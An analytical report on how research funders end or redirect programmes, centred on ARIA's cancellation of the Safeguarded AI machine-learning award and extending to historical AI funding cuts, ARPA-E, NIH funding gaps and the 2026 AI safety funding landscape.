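In autumn 2025 a British agency dropped the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme because it expected AI companies to do much of the work anyway. Unlike the MacArthur Foundation, it stayed in the field and spent the money on other parts of the programme.

Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body with a high degree of independence from ministers, to fund ambitious research. According to ARIA, the government allocated it at least £1 billion in June 2025. It copied DARPA's model, and its programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible two more. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, with £59 million to spend by the end of 2027, under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as "davidad".

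### A gatekeeper for AI

Dalrymple set out the idea in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's founding thesis. He started from a weakness in how developers check AI models. Testers ask a model many questions, or try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour. If they succeed, they know it is unsafe, but if they fail, they have still tried only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every situation in which a system was likely to operate. For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, his method would work roughly like this:

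1. Engineers and AI assistants write a world model, a mathematical description of the grid and of everything uncertain about it, such as demand and the weather.
2. They write a safety specification, an exact statement of what must not happen and how unlikely it has to be.
3. A powerful AI system proposes a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.
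4. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the operators use the controller only if it passes.

Dalrymple's example of a specification set a single limit, a maximum 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI system would harm somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

People have to trust the world model and the specification, but they don't have to trust the AI system that finds the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. If the engineers forget that ice can bring down power lines, the grid may fail even if the proof is flawless. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to review every change to the model and software to watch for conditions that the model did not cover. He also considered having a safe backup controller ready to take over.

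He divided the work into three technical areas, each of which answered a common doubt:

| Area | The doubt | The planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can define safety mathematically in the real world | Languages, databases, a proof checker and interfaces |
| Machine learning | Training AI to meet such a definition would cost too much | AI that helps to write world models, finds proofs and trains controllers |
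| Applications | Nobody would use the result | Working systems for grids, supply chains, clinical trials or similar uses |

Dalrymple's most ambitious hope was that, if scientists everywhere accepted that the method was feasible, rival countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards. Using a simple game-theory model, he estimated that they could have reason to keep the agreement if the world became safe enough to lift the restrictions within 15 years and if, in the meantime, the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

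### The award ARIA never made

ARIA planned to give one British non-profit a single award of £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, for the whole machine-learning area. In its first call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and warned that it might fund none of them. In June it opened the competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October.

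Dalrymple described what happened next in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Applications were about to close when he told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that they could stop so late, but he quickly agreed. They called the chief executive, Ilan Gur, who agreed too. If ARIA kept to its published deadline, this happened by the end of September, two months before the interview appeared.

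Dalrymple's reason was that he now expected general-purpose AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon, without ARIA's help. He said that over the previous year every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had been better than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also exceeded expectations.

### What METR measures

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR first pays people to do software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to the model. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

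p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

An online review of METR's work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives time horizons for software tasks of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3 (both early 2025). The horizon had doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. By February 2026 the pace was about tenfold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. Someone who planned a programme in early 2024 based on the older trend would have been far too cautious.

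The individual figures are uncertain. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that one possible correction would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, and that a 60% cut was possible. But even a 60% cut would undo only 1.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. Dalrymple's claim that AI was improving very fast was therefore well supported.

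It is less clear that he could judge from METR's measure whether he still needed the non-profit. METR tests models on software tasks, not on describing a power grid in mathematics. A 50% success rate would also be good enough for only some parts of his plan. It is excellent in a search for proofs, because the checker rejects every failure and the model can try again. Three independent attempts would find a proof 88% of the time. But the same rate would be alarming for building world models, because no program can check whether a world model has left something out.

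### Where the money went

ARIA moved the £18 million into the first technical area, which it now calls tooling. It was already funding 22 theory projects there and had offered software developers £14.2 million to build the tools (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025)). Dalrymple wanted the extra money to extend the tools beyond physical systems such as power grids to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. The tools would be free for anyone to use, including AI companies.

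A few months later, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications area, in which it had planned to build products for two to four fields. The nine teams from the first phase could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few of the best. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* explains that the planners had thought AI companies might not make risky general-purpose models openly available. Safeguarded systems would then have been a way to use advanced AI without giving everyone access to it, but companies released such models anyway.

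In spring 2026, after almost three years as director, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents such changes as an advantage, arguing that a fixed term forces directors to cut projects that are not working. By December 2026 the team list on the programme's page no longer included Ammann or any other programme director.

In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, and gave a second reason for the change. An international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient. ARIA had not mentioned this in November, when it said its belief in the programme's vision was unchanged. Ammann did not explain what had made an agreement less likely, so her second reason is harder to test than the first. It was also more serious, because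 losing a possible agreement removed the main purpose Dalrymple had given his system, whereas faster progress in AI changed who would build its parts.

The programme now applies its work to cybersecurity. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann explained that AI models had become so good at finding software flaws that defenders could no longer rely on repairing them one at a time, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. HACMS, a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, had already produced flight software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, replaced Gur as ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Ammann offered £20 million, and later in 2026 ARIA awarded £22 million to eight projects. One aim is to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices.

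### Did the expected skills arrive?

Finding proofs used to be extremely slow. Ammann gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify.

AI models have since become much better at this work. Ammann points to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing formal proofs. She also cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Early in 2026, the group that develops Lean, a language for writing checkable proofs, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. That is one property of one library,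 and Ammann chose her examples to attract applicants to her call for proposals. Still, the AI had no special training in theorem proving, and within a year of ARIA's decision it was helping to prove properties of real software without the non-profit.

The non-profit was also supposed to train AI to write world models, reason consistently about uncertain situations, and produce controllers whose safety people could verify. There is much less evidence that AI companies have done these three jobs. In her thesis, Ammann accepts that directly proving that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be tractable. She hopes that AI can instead find "certificates", mathematical objects that imply the system is safe and are much easier to check. ARIA would have learned more about these three skills from its cancelled applications phase.

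The early evidence therefore supports Dalrymple's forecast about proofs, but most of the rest of his forecast remains untested. He acknowledged in 2024 that many researchers thought his method was impossible or too slow to be worth the effort. ARIA's decision did not settle whether they were right, because it stopped the machine-learning work before anyone had tried it.

### A quick decision without outside reviewers

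ARIA made its decision in one conversation and one call. Deciding quickly spared reviewers a competition that would probably have had no winner, and left more time to use the money before the programme ended. Dalrymple also gave up a large part of his own plan, which the chief executives in Guenzel and Liu's study of drug trials were slow to do. Giving it up was probably easier for him because the money stayed in his programme.

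However, ARIA passed up good evidence that it could have had with little extra effort. Its second call for proposals asked applicants to measure how well existing AI tools did each of the non-profit's four jobs, and to predict how much those results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. Dalrymple's decision depended on these questions. He could have waited for the applications, had outside experts read the answers, and still funded nobody. ARIA had planned to use external evaluators for the competition, but Dalrymple does not mention any in his account of the decision to stop it. Nor had he set an exit criterion in 2024 for how fast AI would have to improve before ARIA dropped this part of the plan.

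Applicants bore some of the burden of that speed. A full proposal ran to between 30 and 50 pages and had to include a design for a new organisation, including its board and security arrangements. Applicants also needed outside donors to promise at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. If ARIA funded all five teams in the first phase, they received an average of £200,000 each, but anyone who joined the competition later prepared a proposal at their own expense. ARIA had warned applicants that it might reject every proposal, but not that it might leave them all unread. Dalrymple did not say in the interview how many teams were still preparing proposals, or whether ARIA did anything for them. The teams do not seem to have complained in public, but researchers who may need ARIA's money again have good reason not to.

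An outside review would also have protected ARIA from suspicion about its decision to rely on AI companies. In 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, resigned days after announcing that he was joining Anthropic, following concerns about a conflict of interest (Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role*). Dalrymple did not name Clifford among the people who took part in the decision, which ARIA made about a year earlier, and nothing suggests that Clifford influenced it.

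### Leaving the work to companies

A funder that stops because it expects others to do the work is predicting that they will be willing to do it as well as able. AI companies had good reason to teach their models to find proofs. As Dalrymple pointed out, proof checkers are useful for training because they give immediate feedback and are very hard to fool. The companies have less reason to spend years on a mathematical model of Britain's electricity grid.

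ARIA believed that AI with these skills could do serious harm if misused, so it required the non-profit to have strong security and a board whose only duty was to humanity and society. It barred for-profit companies from the award because it did not expect them to meet these standards. When it stopped the competition, it left the same skills to those companies. This is a weak argument for going ahead with the award, because £18 million could not have stopped companies from developing these skills. But it is a reason to keep some money for the governance work, which no company was going to do by default.

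The cancellation also left the programme's software tools without the non-profit that was supposed to take over their maintenance in 2027. Ammann's thesis lists the tools' long-term upkeep among the programme's unanswered questions.

The new cybersecurity projects may face the same problem as the old award. If general-purpose AI keeps getting better at proving that software is secure, AI companies may reach some of ARIA's targets before its teams do. ARIA has tried to prepare by dividing the projects into eight-week sprints, so that teams can move to harder targets as AI improves. A separate team attacks whatever they build. Ammann has also promised to help the project teams persuade operators of critical infrastructure to use the results, which AI companies may be slower to do.

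## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Only five of the eight funders asked outsiders to judge the work before deciding what to do with it. These two tables compare the decisions and what followed from them.

| Programme | Who decided | Who judged the work | What they measured | Stated goals met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | Defense Department, CIA and NSF | ALPAC, an expert committee | Quality, speed and cost against human translators | No goals agreed in advance |
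| British AI | Science Research Council | Lighthill, alone | Nothing numerical | No goals agreed in advance |
| ARPA speech understanding | ARPA's management | Nobody before the cut | Vocabulary, errors and computing time | Yes, by Harpy |
| Strategic Computing | Congress and DARPA's managers | Schwartz, head of the computing office | New ideas, though the plan had set performance targets | Some |
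| Fifth Generation | Japan's trade ministry | Its committee and friendly foreign scientists | Inferences per second | Yes for speed |
| Human Brain Project | European Commission and the project's board | Commission reviewers and 27 mediators | Scientific credibility and management | Tools yes, simulation no |
| MacArthur's nuclear grants | The foundation's leaders | ORS Impact, a consultancy | Progress towards goals for 2025 | No |
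| Safeguarded AI | Its director and ARIA's executives | The same people | General progress in AI | Never tested |

| Programme | From review to cut | What survived | What ended | When money returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | Up to nine years, though some cuts came first | SYSTRAN | Nearly all US government funding | By the early 1990s |
| British AI | Soon, but no yearly totals exist | Edinburgh and Sussex, Prolog | Robotics at Edinburgh | 1983 |
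| ARPA speech understanding | The cut came ten months before the test | Hearsay-II's design, IBM's own research | A planned second five years | 1984 |
| Strategic Computing | Under six months for the land vehicle | Parallel computers, speech, Navlab | Land vehicle, general expert-system tools | 1991, for basic AI research |
| Fifth Generation | Nine months to the end of the main project | KL1 software, trained engineers | Special machines | No real gap |
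| Human Brain Project | Seven months to a new agreement | Brain atlas, software, chips | The plan to simulate a whole brain | Funding continued until 2023, and a core grant followed in 2024 |
| MacArthur's nuclear grants | Less than a year to the decision, three more to the last payments | Core organisations, most of them worried | Over a third of the field's foundation money | Partly, by 2025 |
| Safeguarded AI | One conversation and a call | The £18 million, for tools | The planned non-profit | It never left the programme |

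### Conclusions broader than the evidence

In both cases, the funders drew a broader conclusion than their evaluators had reached. ALPAC called for more money for computational linguistics, but the agencies carried out only the advice that saved money. MacArthur's evaluators doubted that one strategy would reach its goals, and the foundation left the field.

The European Commission did less than the Human Brain Project's mediators wanted. They called for a rethink of the simulation, but the new agreement mainly changed the management. Lighthill's conclusions were so sweeping that the Research Council could hardly have gone beyond them. Only two of the five funders that had outside advice therefore went further than it recommended.

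Another explanation, which also fits the Commission, is that funders carried out the advice that was easiest for them. That meant letting grants expire in Washington and replacing a committee in Brussels. This is an explanation after the event, but it suggests why the same kind of evaluation led to a mass exit in Washington and a reorganisation in Brussels.

### Targets and survival

Harpy met ARPA's targets, but the programme still ended. DARPA cancelled its land vehicle five months after the vehicle beat its target for road speed. The Human Brain Project, by contrast, ran for eight more years without coming close to the simulation Markram had promised. Japan's machines reached their speed target, and the project closed roughly on schedule.

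In most of these cases, the people deciding whether to end the programme no longer cared about what its targets measured. ARPA's managers wanted a military use, and Schwartz wanted new ideas.

Parallel computing is a counterexample. It far exceeded its 1987 target, DARPA's managers gave it more attention, and it continued into a larger government programme. MacArthur may be another, since missed goals were one of its reasons for leaving.

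### New people in charge

Heilmeier at ARPA, Schwartz at DARPA's computing office and Palfrey at MacArthur had all been in charge for less than two years when their organisations decided on the cuts.

Three cases out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agency's head serves for four years, about half of what the agency does will by chance fall within two years of a new head's arrival. Strategic Computing's first big cuts also came a year before Schwartz arrived, and Dalrymple dropped a large part of his own plan after two years in the job.

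The best evidence that new leaders end projects more readily comes from outside these cases. Guenzel and Liu found that drug companies were slower to abandon delayed trials when the chief executive had not changed. Their finding doesn't show whether the new chief executives or those who stayed made better decisions. New leaders can also reverse a cut, as Craig Fields did for AI research at DARPA.

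### Lost money and lost confidence

Hutchins and Howe, who lived through the decisions on machine translation and British AI, remember the damage to their fields' reputations at least as vividly as the lost grants. These are the memories of people whose fields lost funding. Without yearly funding totals for Britain, nobody can compare the reputational damage there with the lost money.

ARPA's withdrawal from speech recognition did not stop IBM from continuing its research, and MacArthur's exit even brought in a few new donors.

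ALPAC and Lighthill published verdicts on whole subjects under the name of a respected scientific body, whereas ARPA stopped paying without publicly explaining why. The damage to a field may come from the published verdict, but two cases are far too few to establish that, and both verdicts came with funding cuts that could also explain the damage.

### What outlived the goals

Almost every programme left something useful behind, such as SYSTRAN, Edinburgh's Prolog and Europe's brain atlas. Someone usually had to pay to keep that work going, as Siemens did for the Texas translation work and the Commission did for EBRAINS.

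Software and ideas were also easy to copy, but robotics at Edinburgh needed a laboratory and a team, and the university had to rebuild both with Alvey money.

This evidence is biased because histories name the people who stayed or succeeded elsewhere. A doctoral student who gave up on AI in 1974 and went to work for an insurance company is unlikely to appear in them.

### Why eight cases cannot settle the matter

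People remember these cases because they were dramatic, and the participants kept records because they were arguing. A programme that ended sensibly, with little fuss and no harm, would probably have left no history. The eight cases also influenced one another. John Pierce chaired ALPAC and then attacked speech recognition, Lighthill cited ALPAC, DARPA ran two of the programmes, and Japan's project helped start both Strategic Computing and Alvey. The cases therefore amount to fewer than eight independent observations, and the patterns can only be tested on the cases they came from.

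Nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the cut. Waiting longer helps, but the wait can be very long. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) compares ways to store information by their performance for the price. Magnetic tape improved slowly from 1950 and then seemed to level off. A reviewer in the mid-1980s would have had little reason to expect it to beat printed paper, but it did by the mid-1990s. Magnetic disks looked like certain winners in about 1970, made only modest progress for 15 years, and then succeeded too. A funder reviewing either technology at the wrong time could have confidently made the wrong decision.

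Larger samples can answer some of the narrower questions. They show how often a funder stops projects, why it does so, and what happens to people whose funding is delayed or lost.

### How ARPA-E changes and stops projects

ARPA-E records its routine decisions as well as its controversial ones. Goldstein and Kearney used internal data from the agency's first six years, with names removed, and matched each project's quarterly reports with its budget, timeline and output. They treated staff decisions as options, like an investor's options to abandon, shrink or expand a project, and looked for statistical links between these decisions and the project's performance.

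The projects were fairly small, with an average award of $2.3 million for work lasting between six months and four years, according to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*. Every quarter the programme director rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed a critical milestone and might not recover. Overall, 55% of ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The table below shows how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

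| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of ARPA-E's red ratings improved within three months. If projects were as likely to improve after a second red quarter in a row as after a first, a rule that automatically stopped them at that point would have ended about a third of them just before they improved. The true share is probably lower, since repeated failure is a worse sign than a single one, but some projects did recover from several red quarters and run to the end.

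ARPA-E stopped 25 projects early. The National Academies compare this with 440 completed projects, a rate of 6%, but they also report that only 234 projects had finished by December 2015, which would make the rate 11%. Both figures are well below the usual 31% in Guenzel and Liu's drug trials. The comparison is loose, because a drug company has a natural point to stop at the end of each trial phase, but it suggests that ARPA-E, though known for hard milestones, was not especially quick to end projects.

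Staff were much quicker to change projects than to end them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and this undercounts the changes because the database did not flag milestones that staff had only reworded or postponed. Azoulay and colleagues report that budgets and timelines grew more often than they shrank. On average, a project gained $0.2 million and half a year.

Missing targets affected survival at ARPA-E, unlike in the eight programmes. Projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early, and all but three of those that ARPA-E stopped were rated red at the time. Good ratings made a bigger budget more likely, but staff reacted less strongly to success than to failure. The difference between ARPA-E and the eight programmes is most likely due to scale. A programme director compares one project with 20 others that pursue the same goal, but there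 is no similar group of programmes to compare with Strategic Computing. The decision to end a whole programme also depends on budgets and politics as much as on results.

However, the ratings are not independent evidence, because the person who rates a project also recommends whether to stop it. A director may mark a project red because they have lost faith in the team. Directors could also rescue a project by making its milestones easier. The National Academies could not tell whether ratings improved because projects did better or because the milestones had changed.

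Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose budget or timeline was cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size. For example, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would tend to do worse than one planned at $2 million. ARPA-E may have correctly picked out the weaker projects. It is equally possible that the cuts themselves did harm by forcing teams to dismiss people and redesign experiments halfway through. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, and the two lead to opposite advice for funders.

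At ARPA-E, 70% of projects had at least one change of programme director, which makes it possible to test whether a new person in charge leads to cuts. These projects were no more likely to end early than the others, after allowing for the type of organisation, the size of the award and its planned length. A change of director was also associated with a higher chance of a patent application. The analysis covered only 25 early endings, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Replacing a programme director is also a smaller upheaval than replacing the head of the whole agency.

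Nearly all of this evidence comes from one small group. Azoulay and colleagues had all worked on the National Academies' review, two as committee members and two, Goldstein and Kearney, as consultants. A second National Academies review is under way and should have a longer record to work with.

### When renewed money arrives late

ARPA-E sets aside the money for a project's whole life at the start, because Congress could give the agency nothing in any year. Most researchers lack this protection. NIH researchers, for example, usually have to renew their main grant, the R01, every four or five years, and the money sometimes arrives late even when the renewal succeeds. Economists can use these delays to study how a funding gap affects labs whose work the funder has decided to continue.

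*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) uses spending records from 31 universities to compare labs whose renewed money came more than 30 days late with labs whose money came on time. Labs with a single R01 spent 52% less over 16 months, starting three months before the old grant ran out, and 96% less in the worst month. They took about nine months after the grant expired to catch up. Labs with several R01s kept their spending steady. The publication estimates were too imprecise to show whether the gap reduced what the labs published.

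The effect on people is clearer. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked the university records to American tax and earnings data for 2005 to 2018. More than a fifth of the renewed grants had arrived over 30 days late. People in single-grant labs who went through such a gap became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of those affected seem to have left the country, and most of them published less or stopped. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose money had come on time.

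Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers saw the largest rise, 6.1 percentage points, while professors showed no effect on employment. In labs with several grants, the effect was precisely estimated at zero. This supports the view that the missing money caused the harm, because a general slump would have hit those labs too. The delays were not random, since the NIH may renew the projects it likes best more quickly, but the results did not change when Tham and colleagues accounted for how many times a lab had resubmitted its application.

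Funding gaps longer than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of one to three months, which matters particularly to a funder thinking of pausing a programme while it decides what to do. One lab head told the economists that a technician had already found another job by the time the money came through. The eight cases suggested that people remain after a programme's goals are abandoned, but these figures show that this is mostly true of senior people.

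In the same years as several of the eight cases, the US Defense Department made a much larger withdrawal, cutting its funding of university research by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s under political pressure. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that the numbers of university scientists, new doctorates and research results fell afterwards. Young scientists whom the department had funded in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many moved to industry, where some became more likely to file patents. In the technical areas most exposed to the cuts, the number of defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then declined over the long run. An evaluator looking after three or four years might therefore have judged the cuts a success.

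### The American terminations of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration ended thousands of research grants before their agreed end dates. According to *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of researchers in NIH training programmes, such terminations had been rare and usually followed misconduct or other serious violations. This time the administration ended grants mostly because of their subject, especially anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The episode therefore offers little evidence about how to recognise a failing programme, but a great deal about the effects of ending grants abruptly.

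Oliveira et al. (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, counted 2,291 grants that the NIH ended unexpectedly and $2.45 billion that it withdrew. Higher Ed Dive reports that the grants were worth nearly $5.1 billion in total and that the terminations ran from February to mid-August. The government had therefore probably already spent about half the money on projects that now could not finish. Women lost a larger share of their funding than men, partly because they led more of the training and early-career grants. The long-term effects on careers are still unknown, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*.

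Good performance did not protect grants from cancellation. The National Science Foundation ended more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion, including two for GenderMag, a software research project. The project's annual reports had been approved every year, most recently a few weeks before the agency cancelled the grants, according to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026).

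Courts reversed many of the NIH cancellations, and in February 2026 Congress rejected a proposed 40% cut to the agency's budget and gave it a small increase instead. But the disruption had affected more than 380 clinical trials, and an interruption can permanently ruin a trial, as *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health* explains. Jaramillo and Harkness (2026), in *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations*, describe doctoral students who spent months in uncertainty while their fellowships went through freezes, appeals and reinstatements. Tham's results suggest that many people in that position will not wait for their funding to be restored.

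Unlike the cases of the 1960s and 1970s, the terminations also let us separate the effects of fear from those of lost money. The University of Pennsylvania froze hiring on 10 March 2025, and the University of California followed by 19 March, long before Congress had voted on the next year's budget (*Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*). *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine shortly after the changes began. Barely half expected to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. The share expecting to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. These figures measure intentions, and the earlier ones presumably rely on memory, so actual departures may be smaller.

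Economists also changed what they wrote. *Science under Threat* (2026) tracks words that the National Science Foundation had used to screen grants for political reasons. After the screening began, use of these words fell in working papers from American universities that depend heavily on the foundation, relative to papers from other American universities and from British ones. The drop also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal money. An earlier version of *Science under Threat* concluded that only self-censorship could explain this, which slightly overstates the case because a researcher without a federal grant may still hope to win one. One way of assigning authors to universities also makes the effect smaller and statistically insignificant. Still, the reduced use of these words in papers without federal funding is the best evidence that a funder's signal can affect people who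 have lost no money.

Private donors could do little to make up the loss. Foundations that normally support research on inclusion were overwhelmed by requests from scientists who had lost federal grants. MacArthur's exit had affected one small field, whereas in 2025 researchers from thousands of projects were looking for money at the same time.

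## How AI safety research is funded and stopped in 2026

AI safety researchers outside the AI companies depend mainly on private donors, and one donor provides more than half of the money. Giving will probably triple between 2025 and 2026. Even so, some funds are closing and some research teams are dropping methods. In two recent cases, the people running the work decided to stop it themselves.

### Who pays

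The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these sums in millions of dollars, and many of them are estimates.

| Funder | Background | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
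| Longview Philanthropy | Advises large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from more than a dozen donors | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
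| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | 7 | 33 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient's share of the total falls from 72% to 54%, but much of that fall depends on uncertain figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. By November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI. Longview's $200 million figure comes from hiring material that it has since taken down. If the foundation gave nothing and Longview gave the same amount as in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 68%.

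The list also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and was expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding those two sums to Coefficient's raises the share only from 54% to 56%. SFF and Lightcone use their own evaluators, so applicants there get a second opinion, even though part of the money also comes from Moskovitz.

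Coefficient Giving's own figures differ slightly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It then committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its own figure for 2025 would put its share that year at 69%.

The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. It also leaves out the Alignment Project, a £27 million pool run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other partners include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and ARIA, so adding the whole pool to the table would count more money twice. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101, then funded 60 after expert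 reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

### What one refusal means

If Coefficient turns down an applicant, they have few other places to ask for a similar sum. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not answer most proposals. Longview had no open calls in November. The six funders that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists as taking general applications expect to give $142 million between them, or 8% of the total.

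Whether that is enough depends on the size of the project. Somebody who needs $20,000 can apply to BlueDot, which takes five days on average to decide on grants of that size. Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on controlling AI systems people cannot fully trust, is receiving more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. Half of that grant would be more than half of SFF's giving for 2026. Kairos, which brings new people into the field, has raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient alone. If Coefficient refused to renew grants like these, the organisations would probably have to lay off staff, so they are as exposed as the single-grant laboratories that Tham studied.

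Some organisations have spread the risk across several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research non-profit's supporters. But Coefficient provides a larger share of AI safety funding than MacArthur did of nuclear security funding.

Coefficient Giving expects to "keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones", to make room for its most important bets. It has also cut the number of people who can block a grant, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. One $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. This change probably makes Coefficient less likely to wrongly reject a proposal that someone there already likes, but it does little for a proposal that interests none of its grantmakers.

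A dominant funder may also discourage criticism. EA Funds, which runs several small grant funds, once planned to separate from Open Philanthropy, partly to make people more willing to disagree with the larger funder. It also wanted small and medium-sized projects to rely less on a single source of money.

A grant can fall through even after a funder has recommended it. In October 2026, SFF withdrew one recommendation three days after publishing it because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Its stated reason did not concern the quality of the research. The recipient kept an earlier, smaller grant.

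### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave small grants to individuals and new projects, many of which had no other funder. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it.

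Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave his reasons for closing it in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and added that his colleagues might not share all of them. Other funders had started making the kinds of grants that few had made in 2017, and the fund's managers had other work that they thought mattered more. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just founded Lightcone Commons, where several donors choose among the same applications. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmakers could develop the deep knowledge needed to spot neglected ideas, although he accepted that a steady flow of small grants needs full-time staff.

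His last reason was legal. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and the grants he was most excited about often went to individuals, companies or work close to politics. Such grants took a lot of time and created risks for the charity, so he had begun to limit what he would consider. He did not list failed grants among his reasons.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, led by a new full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Parikh argued that the old fund's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people, so a new team should build its own record under a new name.

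The managers forwarded applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed to share them, so those applicants did not have to apply again. They also promised to answer everyone who was still waiting and to notify anyone whose proposal they sent to the new fund. ARIA left its applicants much worse off when it cancelled its competition just before the deadline.

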